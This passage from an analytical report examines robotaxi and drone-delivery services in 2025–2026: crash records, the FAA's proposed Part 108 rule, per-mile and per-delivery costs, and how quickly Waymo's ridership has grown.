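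The DMV also had to consider whether Waymo could fix the fault, and the company's first repair had failed. The order creates a risk of its own, because some people who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway will ride with a human driver instead, and human drivers crash in construction zones too. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two risks.

### Tesla's missing numbers

Tesla has to report its robotaxi crashes under the same federal order, but it has not published the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. In the service's first months, NHTSA also withheld the crash descriptions at Tesla's request as confidential business information, so outsiders could not tell who had hit whom. In February 2026 Fortune reported an estimate that Tesla's robotaxis were four to eight times worse than human drivers. Such calculations relied on estimated mileage and a small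 number of crashes, and Tesla had employees in nearly all the cars at the time.

The 10 million autonomous miles that Tesla announced in December 2026 are far too few to judge deaths but would be enough to judge injuries. Over that distance in Austin, human drivers would have about 33 injury crashes by Waymo's benchmark, while a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about five. Chance would be unlikely to hide a difference that large. Tesla could settle the question by publishing its injury crashes alongside the miles its cars drove with nobody aboard to intervene.

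## Drone delivery in 2025 and 2026

Drone delivery companies publish much less about their operations than Waymo does. They announce how many towns they serve and sometimes how many people live within range, but seldom how many parcels they deliver in a year or how many flights go wrong. Even so, drone delivery has clearly grown a great deal since 2024.

### Amazon's plan for 500 towns

On 19 August 2026 Amazon announced that it would serve nearly 500 American cities and towns by the end of the year, six times as many as it served then. It was flying from 11 sites in 10 metropolitan areas, including Phoenix, Tampa, Detroit, Houston and Dallas, according to the company's own account (Greenawalt, 2026, *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*). The company's list does not include College Station, the Texas town whose residents had complained about the noise.

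Each site covers about 175 square miles, a circle roughly 7.5 miles in radius. The August network reached about 80 towns, or seven or eight per site. At that ratio, Amazon would need about 65 sites to reach 500 towns, and it had named only five more metropolitan areas: Chicago, Syracuse, Cleveland, Atlanta and Boise. It could manage with fewer sites in areas with many small suburbs, such as those around Chicago and Cleveland, but the target still looked hard to reach in four and a half months. By early December, Amazon had not announced that it had reached the target.

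The number of towns is a poor measure of how many people use the service. Amazon expected its network to reach communities with "tens of millions of customers" by the end of the year, but some addresses in the listed postcodes are not eligible. A parcel must weigh no more than five pounds and fit in a large shoebox. Amazon says more than 60 per cent of the items customers buy most often meet these limits. Most orders arrive about an hour after checkout, and the fastest take about half an hour.

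Amazon said only that its drones had delivered "hundreds of thousands" of parcels in the year to August and were delivering "thousands" a day, up from about 100 in total by May 2023. Its goal is 500 million a year by 2030, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Even at 5,000 a day, it would deliver less than 2 million a year.

### Wing, Zipline and the services abroad

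Wing, Alphabet's drone company, is growing mainly through Walmart, whose car parks give it launch sites close to customers. In January 2026 the two companies said they would add drone delivery at 150 more stores and have it at more than 270 by 2027, as they expand towards nearly 20 metropolitan areas.

Zipline has moved beyond hospitals and now delivers Walmart orders around Dallas. Its newer drone hovers high above the house and lowers a small container on a cable. Thrusters on the container steer it to the doorstep. In Africa the company flies in Rwanda, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya and Ivory Coast. In November 2025 the US State Department promised it up to $150 million to expand its service from about 5,000 health facilities to 15,000, with African governments paying for the deliveries.

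Manna, the leading service in Ireland, flies takeaway meals and groceries to homes in the western suburbs of Dublin, where some residents object to the noise. Meituan, which runs China's largest food-delivery app, instead flies drones on fixed routes from shopping centres to kiosks in places such as parks and office districts, and customers walk there to collect their orders. Fixed routes to kiosks avoid gardens and overhead wires, but the service only helps people near a kiosk.

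| Company | Places served | People in range | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 11 US sites in August 2026, and Darlington in England | "Tens of millions" planned for the end of 2026 | "Hundreds of thousands" from January to August 2026 |
| Wing | Parts of several US metropolitan areas, and Australia | About 40 million planned for 2027 with Walmart | About 750,000 in all by January 2026 |
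| Zipline | Five African countries, the Dallas area and others | Up to 130 million planned in Africa | 2 million in all by January 2026 |
| Manna | Mainly western Dublin | No comparable figure | More than 200,000 in all by late 2025 |
| Meituan | 53 routes at the end of 2024 | No comparable figure | More than 450,000 orders in all by the end of 2024 |

The companies supplied all these figures, and the older ones are out of date. Most of the delivery counts are running totals since a company began, so they don't show how many of the people in range order anything. They do show that Zipline's growth has sped up. Zipline had passed a million deliveries by April 2024, according to AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes*, more than seven years after it started in Rwanda. Its second million took less than two years.

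### How a drone notices other aircraft

Most drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight rely on the radio broadcasts that aircraft must make near busy airports. The transmitter, called ADS-B Out, gives an aircraft's position, height and speed at least once a second, and the drone company's software projects both flight paths forward. If **r** is the aircraft's position relative to the drone and **v** its relative velocity, they will be closest after a time

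t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between them will then be |**r** + **v**t|. Suppose a helicopter 3 km to the east is flying west at 60 metres a second, while the drone flies north at 25. They will be closest in about 43 seconds, a little over 1,150 metres apart. Drone engineers commonly aim to stay at least 2,000 feet (610 metres) away horizontally or 250 feet vertically, so this drone can carry on. If the predicted gap were too small, the software would turn the drone, bring it lower or land it. On simpler systems a person has to do that.

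Aircraft that broadcast nothing are harder to detect. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, lists gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters among the aircraft that don't have to carry the transmitter outside controlled airspace. Cameras can look for them in every direction at once, while microphones can identify particular engines and propellers by their sound but work best in quiet, remote places.

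By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, and most relied solely or mainly on ADS-B. Pilots' groups told GAO that combining ADS-B with another sensor was safest. But extra equipment adds weight, which shortens a small drone's range and makes it more dangerous if it falls.

Drones are generally not allowed to transmit ADS-B, because so many of them could clog the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. A drone may therefore receive a helicopter's exact position while nothing in the helicopter's cockpit shows the drone.

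### What Part 108 would change

On 7 August 2025, the FAA published Part 108, its proposed general rule for drone flights beyond the operator's visual line of sight. Under the proposal, delivery companies would no longer have to make their drones comply with the rules for air carriers or seek a separate waiver for each rule they could not meet.

Responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the company. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, each company with an operating certificate would appoint an operations supervisor, responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who would watch the drones and step in when needed. Both would need security checks but not a pilot's licence. The FAA would still approve each area of operation, including its boundaries, launch sites and approximate number of daily flights.

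Manufacturers would no longer need a traditional airworthiness certificate, which took Matternet about four years to get. They would instead test a drone against standards written by industry bodies and accepted by the FAA, then declare that it complies. The manufacturer would also set the drone's weather, speed and range limits, and the operator would have to stay within them, according to the American law firm Pillsbury.

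Under the proposal, the FAA would supervise a company according to the size and number of its drones and how many people lived below them. The proposal sorts land into five categories of population density, from remote country to the centres of big cities, using estimates by Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A simple permit would cover up to 100 active delivery drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds, in the three least crowded categories. Operations beyond those limits would need an operating certificate, with a formal safety management system and closer inspection (DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025)). Drones could fly over people, but not over concerts, sporting events or crowded parks.

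Amazon could not use the simple permit because its MK30 drone, with a maximum weight of 82 pounds, is too heavy. Wing's 14-pound drone is well under the weight limit, but Wing could soon exceed the permit's limit of 100 drones.

To help drones keep clear of one another, a companion rule, Part 146, would have the FAA license automated data service providers. These providers would compare the planned flights of different companies and warn of conflicts. A delivery company could become its own provider or hire one. Wing and Zipline have worked this way around Dallas since 2024.

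### The dispute over who gives way

Today a small drone must give way to every other aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would reverse that in some places, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a later notice asking for more comments.

| Situation of the crewed aircraft | Who gives way |
|---|---|
| Broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative | Drone |
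| Taking off or landing at an airport or heliport | Drone |
| In the controlled airspace around busy airports (Classes B and C) | Drone |
| Over the most densely populated land (Category 5) | Drone |
| Anywhere else, without broadcasting | Crewed aircraft |

Under the FAA's proposal, drones would need to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 land. Everywhere else, the pilots of those aircraft would have to spot the drone. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed this part. The National Agricultural Aviation Association complained in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". AOPA, the main association of American private pilots, asked the FAA to keep the existing rules and to make drones detect every aircraft,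 whether or not it broadcasts.

A rough calculation supports the pilots. A crop duster at 140 miles an hour and a drone at 60, flying towards each other, close the gap at about 89 metres a second. FAA guidance allows a pilot 12.5 seconds to spot another aircraft, recognise the danger and avoid it, so the crop duster's pilot would have to spot the drone from about 1,100 metres. At that distance, a drone 1.5 metres across looks as big as a one-millimetre dot seen from 75 centimetres. The pilot is also watching for wires and trees. Lights on the drone would help, but probably not enough in daylight.

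When they met the FAA in January 2026, drone makers and their trade groups generally favoured having crewed aircraft broadcast their positions. Many commenters were interested in portable transmitters that would cost less than full ADS-B, and some thought compulsory transmitters were the only workable protection. Others objected that detecting aircraft that don't broadcast would require very expensive equipment of unproven value. A transmitter has the advantage of making an aircraft visible to every suitably equipped drone at once.

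The dispute is partly about who should pay. The FAA had considered requiring all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to carry ADS-B, but did not propose it because of the cost. In January it was still asking whether any cheaper approved device was on sale, and how soon one could be. It would be hard to justify making aircraft that don't broadcast their position give way before their owners can buy a suitable device.

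*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the trade association AUVSI, welcomed an end to the "patchwork of waivers and exemptions", which it blamed for slowing the industry. But Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reported a worry among drone companies that the FAA's proposed rule was in some respects narrower than what the agency already allowed them. Their objections included the rule's population categories.

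In 2024, Congress told the FAA to publish a proposed rule within four months and a final rule within 16 months after that. The proposal came nearly 11 months late. A June 2025 presidential order asked for the final rule sooner, within 240 days, which meant February or April 2026 depending on how the days were counted. Both dates passed without a final rule. The rule went to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

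### Cranes and cables

The best-documented crashes of these two years involved Amazon's MK30 and objects fixed to the ground or standing on it. None of the crashes involved silent aircraft. A drone has to detect objects on the ground differently from aircraft. It can follow a stored map of buildings and masts, but the map omits anything that appeared after it was made, so the company must also look for new obstacles and the drone must check the delivery spot with its own sensors.

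At the start of 2025, Amazon suspended deliveries for about two months to change the altitude software that had failed in its December 2024 test crashes. In February it tested an emergency landing of its MK30 drone at Pendleton, Oregon. Employees put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended to avoid it, but struck the cart. After landing, it rose again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gave the probable cause as the MK30's failure to stay clear of an obstacle.

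On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix, nine minutes apart. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from a rooftop twice a day, and their 6:58 scan that morning found nothing. Workers raised the crane between 7:30 and 8:00, and the first drone struck it at 9:49, before the midday scan. The crane's tip was about 197 feet up, and the drones' planned altitude was about 200 feet.

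The second drone did not leave its base until 9:56, seven minutes after the first had stopped sending data, according to the board's factual report as republished by NTSB Reports (2025). Either someone at Amazon did not know that a drone had vanished on the route, or nobody closed it. The report does not yet give a probable cause. A rule halting flights on any route where a drone is lost would have prevented the second crash, even without better sensors. Nobody was hurt, although a battery caught fire. Amazon paused the service and resumed it two days later, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*.

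Amazon's MK30 delivery drones have hit overhead cables at least twice. In November 2025, one clipped an internet cable while climbing after a delivery in Waco, Texas. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB declined to. On 20 November 2026, another delivered a bottle of shampoo in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, then hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed and lost a propeller. The customer had seen that it was about to rise into the wire (Kimmins (2026), in *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*). The drone landed on a neighbour's garage or shed, tangled in power lines, and the utility briefly cut power to a house to remove it, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*. Amazon reported no injuries, and the FAA opened an investigation.

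Cables are hard to see because they are thin. In a camera with a 90-degree view and 2,000 pixels across, each pixel covers about 0.8 milliradians. A cable one centimetre thick covers about three pixels at 4 metres but less than one at 20 metres, where it can disappear into the background. Software can still pick out a faint line over a long stretch, or refuse any yard with a cable nearby, but the company loses a customer with each refusal.

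Early in 2026, between the two cable strikes, an MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Amazon reported "hundreds of thousands" of deliveries by August, or at least 200,000, and the press reported two crashes in service from January to November. That is at most about one reported crash per 100,000 deliveries, though minor crashes may have gone unreported. At Amazon's target of 500 million deliveries a year, the same rate would mean about 5,000 crashes a year of drones that weigh up to 82 pounds. Part 108 would require companies to report to the FAA their flight hours, unplanned landings and any damage above $500, which would let the agency calculate the rate properly.

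## What a driverless ride and a drone delivery cost

Robotaxis and drones remove the largest cost of a trip, the driver's or courier's time, but their operators must pay for sensors, computers and people who assist the machines remotely. Neither Waymo nor any large drone company publishes what a trip costs it, so outsiders must estimate the cost from prices, official statistics and some guesswork.

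### Lidar, from $75,000 to about $200

The lidar on Google's early cars cost about three times as much as the Toyota Prius it was mounted on. IndustryWeek reported that John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told the Detroit motor show in January 2017 that the company had cut the cost by 90 per cent. That implies about $7,500, though Krafcik gave no current price. Google had bought its first units from Velodyne, and according to The Drive's *Google’s Self-Driving Car Arm Waymo Cuts Lidar Prices by 90 Percent*, the company had made its own since December 2015. So Krafcik was probably comparing a supplier's price with Waymo's production cost, and if so, part of the saving was the supplier's profit.

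The later price cuts came from companies that sold lidar to carmakers for driver aids, above all Hesai, a Chinese manufacturer.

| Date | Unit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Top lidar on the market | $75,000 or more |
| 2017 | Waymo's own lidar | About $7,500, from Krafcik's percentage |
| 2022 | Hesai's target for a carmakers' unit | $500 |
| 2024 | Hesai AT128 | About $400 |
| 2025 | Hesai ATX | Under $200 |
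| July to September 2026 | Average of all Hesai lidars | About $200 |

The last figure is calculated from Gasgoo's *Hesai Robot Power Module Shipments Exceed 35,000 Sets* (2026). Hesai took in 1.07 billion yuan that quarter, including 90.5 million from newer businesses such as robot parts. Dividing the rest by the 729,673 lidars it delivered gives an average price of about 1,340 yuan. The price has fallen by an average of 29 per cent a year since 2009.

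Much of the fall in lidar prices came from putting the parts onto chips. The unit on Google's cars had 64 separate lasers, which workers had to align with their detectors. A chip factory can make many lasers or detectors side by side in one piece, already in position. KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong* reports that Hesai struggled to get its lidar below $500 until it began to make its own lasers, receivers and drivers (the circuits that fire the lasers). The Star's *China's Hesai to halve lidar prices next year* (2024) also attributes the ATX's price to chips that Hesai developed itself.

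The other big change was volume. Hesai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives research spending of $64 million and deliveries of 1.1 million lidars, so research cost about $58 per lidar, even including Hesai's spending on robots. A company that spent the same amount and sold 10,000 units would have to recover $6,400 on each. Hesai's production costs came to about $125 per lidar, and it made a small net profit, so it is not relying on losses to win market share.

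Lidar prices have fallen partly because companies are selling simpler devices. Google's lidar scanned a full circle, while mass-market units usually scan only the area ahead. The average price at Hesai's rival RoboSense fell 52 per cent in a year, to 1,336 yuan, but EVMagz reports that about half of the units RoboSense shipped that quarter were cheap blind-spot sensors and lidars for robotic lawnmowers.

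Waymo does not publish the cost of its current lidars, and a robotaxi needs several long-range ones. As a rough guide, The Bamboo Works' *Hesai hits 2025 profit target one quarter ahead of schedule* projects that cars with Level 3 automation will carry three to six lidars worth $500 to $1,000 in total. Even if Waymo's four cost five times as much, they would add no more than $5,000 to the price of the car. Cost is now a weak argument for leaving lidar out, which leaves Musk's other argument, that sensors disagree.

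### The price of the whole car

The remaining expense is the car itself, the computers, the other sensors and the work of fitting them. Estimates of the total vary widely.

| Vehicle | Base vehicle | Driving equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's Jaguar, fifth generation | $75,000 | About $100,000 | $175,000 to $200,000 |
| Waymo's Ojai, sixth generation | $32,000 to $38,000 | Under $20,000 | $75,000 to $125,000 |
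| Tesla Model Y | No separate figure | Cameras only | About $45,000 |
| Baidu's RT6 | No separate figure | No separate figure | $28,000 to $30,000 |

The Jaguar figures are the best supported. om.co's *Is Waymo Worth $126 Billion?* (2026) cites Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, for the split between car and equipment costs. The higher total, in The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build*, is a Morgan Stanley estimate.

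Morgan Stanley estimates that an Ojai costs $125,000, more than twice the $58,000 combined price of the van ($38,000) and its equipment ($20,000). Import duties on the Chinese-built van might explain part of the gap, along with the work of fitting the equipment, which FutureSearch says Waymo does in Mesa, Arizona. The equipment price is also a forecast of what the hardware "is expected to cost", according to Electrek, and may assume much larger production runs. The $125,000 estimate is safer to use until Waymo publishes its own figure.

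The Chinese and Tesla prices also come from outside analysts. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* gives the price of Baidu's car, and the blog Live in the Future gives the price of the Model Y.

### Paying people to help from a distance

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether robotaxis make money. California's data allow a first estimate of that rate. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the state from July to September 2026. Over 33.3 million miles, that is about one every 206 miles.

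The stops averaged 73 an hour. If we assume each took five minutes of somebody's time, about six people would be busy at any moment. The company needs more than six, because requests arrive in bunches and a waiting car may be blocking a street. A common rule for call centres is to add twice the square root of the average load, which gives about 11 people. A fleet ten times as large would need about 77, only seven times as many, so the staff cost per car falls as the fleet grows.

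The rule fails when the requests have a common cause. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. So many Waymo cars sent requests for help at once that the staff fell behind and cars stood still at junctions.

Waymo employs far more people than this calculation suggests. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for about 3,000 vehicles, according to a company statement that Human Progress quotes. At California's rate, each agent would have handled fewer than two stops an hour. Waymo probably employs the extra agents to answer quickly at the busiest times, and perhaps to handle requests that the cars send without stopping.

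Even so, remote assistance costs little. If Waymo had 3,000 to 4,000 cars in the second quarter of 2026, its 51 million driverless miles that quarter come to between 140 and 190 miles a day per car. At 150 miles a day, with one agent for every 43 cars and an assumed wage of $25 an hour, remote assistance costs about 9 cents a mile. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators used to require about one remote operator for every three cars, but have since loosened the rule. At the same wage, the old ratio would cost $1.33 a mile, more than all the other costs of an Ojai combined.

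### Dividing by the miles that carry someone

A robotaxi costs money on every mile but earns it only with a rider aboard. If F is a car's yearly cost, M the miles it drives in a year and u the share of those miles with a rider, then

cost per passenger mile = F / (M × u)

The table's figures for insurance, maintenance, cleaning and energy come from Live in the Future and are a blogger's assumptions, not company data. The table spreads the price of the car over four years and assumes 150 miles a day and the remote staffing given above. The Jaguar costs $175,000 and the Ojai $125,000.

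| Yearly cost per car | Jaguar | Ojai |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | $43,750 | $31,250 |
| Insurance | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Maintenance | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Cleaning and depot | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Remote staff | $5,100 | $5,100 |
| Energy | $2,280 | $2,280 |
| Total | $69,130 | $55,630 |
| Per mile driven | $1.26 | $1.02 |
| Per passenger mile, 58% of miles with a rider | $2.18 | $1.75 |
| Per passenger mile, 52.1% with a rider | $2.42 | $1.95 |

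The Jaguar's $1.26 a mile is close to the $1.40 that the investment researcher Asplund estimates for Waymo in *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*. The vehicle makes up more than half of the total, so the cost per mile depends heavily on how long the cars last. A Jaguar that ran for six years would cost about 50 cents less per passenger mile. The $5,000 a year for cleaning and the depot looks low. It comes to $14 a day, which would pay for about half an hour of work and leave nothing for rent.

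The last two rows use data from Waymo's California fleet. The share of miles with a rider had risen from 45 to about 58 per cent as the service matured. At 58 per cent, each mile with a rider costs 1.7 times as much as a mile driven. Between July and September 2026, 47.9 per cent of the miles had no rider, which raised the multiplier to 1.9. For comparison, the California Air Resources Board estimated that human ride-hail drivers in the state covered about 39 per cent of their miles without a passenger in 2018.

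Waymo's cars drove 18 per cent more miles in California that quarter than in the one before, but gave 3 per cent fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, cars may have been preparing new areas for service, and the partial return to freeways may have left them poorly distributed. The first two would be temporary costs of growth. But if Waymo simply has more cars than customers need, it would have to lower its fares or slow its expansion.

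### Fares and losses

Waymo rides have cost more than rides with a human driver. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected nearly 90,000 offers for the same times and routes in San Francisco in March and April 2025. The average was $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft, according to CleanTechnica. Obi repeated the comparison the next winter with nearly 95,000 rides across San Francisco and the South Bay. Waymo's average had fallen to just under $20 and Uber's had risen to about $17.50, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). A 15 per cent tip to the Uber driver would have closed that gap.

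Tesla's rides were by far the cheapest, at about $8 each, but that price is a poor guide to its costs because it was still paying employees to sit in the cars. An employee who earns $25 an hour and accompanies two rides an hour adds $12.50 to the cost of each ride.

Asplund estimates that Waymo was earning $355 million a year, or about $17 a ride, in February 2026, when it gave 400,000 rides a week. In California its cars drove 8.2 miles per ride between July and September, including miles without passengers, so a ride would cost Waymo about $10.30 in a Jaguar and $8.30 in an Ojai. At $17 a ride and 19 rides a day, a $125,000 Ojai would pay for itself in about 16 months. FutureSearch estimates three or four months, but it counts only the base vehicle and not the self-driving equipment.

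Yet the business loses a great deal of money. Alphabet reports Waymo's results only as part of a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The loss was $1.43 billion in the same quarter a year earlier. The division also includes internet services and other ventures, so Waymo's share of the loss is unknown.

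Running the cars can explain only a small part of the division's loss. At half a million rides a week, Waymo earns about $110 million a quarter and, by the figures above, spends about $67 million on the rides. Even if the true cost were five times as high, the rides would lose about $225 million a quarter, a ninth of the division's loss. Most of the loss must come from expenses that a cost per mile leaves out, such as engineers, computing, mapping and preparing new cities, or from Alphabet's other ventures.

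More rides would spread those costs, but at a surplus of $6.70 a ride, Waymo would need about 23 million rides a week to cover the whole division's loss, nearly 50 times as many as it gives now. Meanwhile, investors are funding the losses. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, and borrowed another $5 billion in October, its first loan. Together, the two sums would cover about two and a half years of the division's losses at the present rate.

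### Labour in a drone delivery

A drone costs much less than a robotaxi and uses hardly any energy. The 74 watt-hours that Rodrigues and colleagues measured for a short delivery cost about a cent. Most of the expense is the people who supervise the flight:

labour per delivery = people × hourly wage / (drones × deliveries per drone per hour)

If a supervisor costs $50 an hour and each drone makes two deliveries an hour, the cost per delivery depends almost entirely on how many drones one person may supervise.

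| Supervision | Labour per delivery |
|---|---|
| A pilot and an observer for one drone | $50.00 |
| A pilot for one drone | $25.00 |
| One person for 5 drones | $5.00 |
| One person for 20 drones | $1.25 |
| One person for 40 drones | $0.63 |

The first savings in this table depended on rules about how many drones one person could fly. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), a company flying beyond the pilot's sight needed one pilot per drone unless the FAA had also given it a waiver to fly several at once. The proposed Part 108 would let one person watch several drones without that waiver. Going from one drone per person to 20 saves $23.75 a delivery, while going from 20 to 40 saves only another 62 cents.

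Published estimates of the full cost differ mainly for the same reason. McKinsey's *Drones take to the sky, potentially disrupting last-mile delivery* estimates the direct cost of delivering one parcel at about $13.50, of which labour makes up as much as 95 per cent. McKinsey judged this too expensive to compete even with a van making a single delivery, and thought one operator might have to manage as many as 20 drones.

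*The Economics of Air vs Road*, by the delivery-software company Hypaship, estimates that the cost of a drone delivery could fall to about $1.80 with 20 drones per operator, compared with $1.90 a parcel for a full van. The van figure is based on a total of $190 for about 100 parcels on a dense route. Drones therefore have their best chance with single urgent orders, which would otherwise require a courier to make a special trip.

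The investment firm ARK Invest made the lowest of these estimates, 88 cents a delivery for Amazon. IEEE Spectrum's *The Economics of Drone Delivery* explains that ARK assumed 10 to 12 drones per operator, while analysts who assumed more pilots would be needed estimated $10 to $17. ARK acknowledged that its result was sensitive to the cost of labour and to little else. But it also assumed 400 million deliveries a year, more than 100 times Amazon's rate of "thousands" a day in August 2026.

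Actual costs have been far higher. In 2024 the chief executive of DroneUp, which flew for Walmart, said that each delivery cost the company about $30 and would have to cost less than $7 to compete. Walmart's customers had paid $3.99 for the service when it expanded in 2022. Amazon has charged Prime members about $10 and other customers about $15. The companies set these fees to attract customers, so they are a poor guide to what the flights cost.

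Two other costs remain no matter how many drones one person may supervise. The first is the labor of packing orders, loading drones and changing or charging their batteries. A worker who earns $25 an hour and prepares 15 orders in that time adds $1.67 to each, more than the $1.25 a supervisor adds at 20 drones. The second is idle time, because staff are paid even when nobody is ordering. If the drones flew only a quarter of the deliveries they could make, the supervisor's share would rise to $5 and the loader's to as much as $6.67, so a base in a suburb with few orders could lose money even under the most generous supervision rules.

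## How fast the two technologies spread

Robotaxis took longer than delivery drones to reach the public but have grown much faster since. Both businesses need far more customers to cover their fixed costs.

Six robots finished DARPA's mock-city course in November 2007, and Waymo opened driverless rides to everyone in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, so going from a convincing demonstration to a public service took almost thirteen years. Waymo needed another five and a half years to reach 500,000 rides a week. Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* (2026) gives "just over a decade" from the DARPA races to Waymo's commercial service in California. That fits Waymo's 2018 launch in Arizona, which used safety drivers, but California did not let Waymo charge for rides until 2022.

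Wing made its first test deliveries to farmers in Queensland in 2014. Zipline was flying blood to Rwandan hospitals in 2016, and Wing opened a commercial service for households in Canberra in 2019. But even if Amazon's "thousands" of parcels a day in August 2026 meant 5,000, that would be 35,000 a week, about a fourteenth of Waymo's weekly rides.

Wing's running totals suggest that drone delivery has not grown steadily. Its total rose from about 100,000 deliveries in August 2021 to 200,000 in March 2022, or roughly 14,000 a month. By January 2026 it had reached about 750,000, an average of 12,000 a month over nearly four years. These totals are rounded, but steady growth would have raised the average. Zipline's rate of deliveries, by contrast, has increased.

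### The S-shaped curve

Diffusion, the spread of a technology to common use, often follows an S-shaped curve over time: a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off. The usual formula for it is the logistic equation, in which N is the number of users, K the ceiling and r the early growth rate:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

People often take up a product because they see others using it, so growth is proportional to N. It is also proportional to the part of the market that remains unfilled, 1 − N/K. The solution is

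N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which the technology reaches half its ceiling.

While N is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the number of users grows by a nearly constant percentage, so it doubles at regular intervals. If it doubles every T months, then after t months N₂ = N₁ × 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms gives the doubling time:

T = t · ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

Doubling takes longer as the market fills. When the number of users reaches half its ceiling, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its early value, but more users are joining per month than at any other time. Growing from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes about 6.3 times as long as an early doubling.

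### How fast Waymo's rides have doubled

Oh's *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* reports that Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and 250,000 in April 2025, which means ridership doubled about every 4.7 months on average. The next doubling took eleven months, with Waymo reaching 500,000 in March 2026, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. On 4 November, the investment research firm Sacra still put weekly rides at "more than 500,000". If ridership had kept doubling every 4.7 months after April 2025, it would have been about 4 million a week by then.

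Companies tend to announce round numbers, so the monthly counts that Waymo must report to California are a better guide to its growth. The table compares the September counts for 2023 to 2026. The 2023 and 2024 counts come from *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership*, the 2025 count from Donnelly's *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*, and the 2026 count from Hubbard.

| September | Rides in California | Compared with a year earlier | Doubling time |
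|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38,473 | No paid service | None |
| 2024 | 354,124 | 9.2 times as many | 3.7 months |
| 2025 | About 1 million | 2.8 times as many | 8 months |
| 2026 | 1,528,823 | 1.5 times as many | About 20 months |

A logistic curve fitted to these numbers does not give a reliable ceiling, because the ceiling moves whenever Waymo opens a new area or cuts its fares. A curve through the first three Septembers levels off at about 1.2 million rides a month, which Waymo has already passed. A curve through the last three levels off at about 1.7 million, which would mean that Waymo has almost finished growing in California, but that estimate is no more reliable.

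Waymo's growth has come in jumps. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, Abdelhalim's analysis of 13.8 million California trips up to December 2025, reports that monthly growth averaged 15 per cent but reached 50 per cent in mid-2024, when Waymo expanded into Los Angeles and ended its waiting list in San Francisco. People were already waiting for rides, so the pace of growth depended on when Waymo admitted them.

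### Why growth slowed in 2026

Of the explanations for slower growth, regulatory delay is the most favourable to Waymo. The company waited from late January to mid-August for the CPUC to approve its larger California operating area and its new van, the Ojai. In July, Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) described the delay as "now slowing" Waymo, which also could not charge for rides in the Ojai. But Hubbard found that growth was already slowing in the first quarter, when the application was at most two months old.

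The freeway halt that began in May better explains the summer drop. Waymo's weekly rides in California reached 330,400 in April, then fell to about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August. They rose to 357,000 in September, after the cars had begun to return to the freeways. That was only 8 per cent above April, and at that pace rides would take almost four years to double.

Waymo may also be running short of new customers in its oldest cities. The research firm YipitData estimated that robotaxis take 15 per cent of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16 per cent in Phoenix, according to an August article on the Russian technology site iXBT (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Waymo charges more than Uber, and the people willing to pay extra may already be using it.

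The data on empty miles fit that explanation. Abdelhalim found that Waymo's cars drove 5.1 miles without a passenger per trip in August 2023 but only about 2.8 at the end of 2025, and that the wait between trips fell to about 18 minutes. By the third quarter of 2026, the empty distance had risen to 3.9 miles per trip, so a shortage of cars can't explain the slowdown. Competition from other paid robotaxis can't explain it either, because Waymo had none in the state, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

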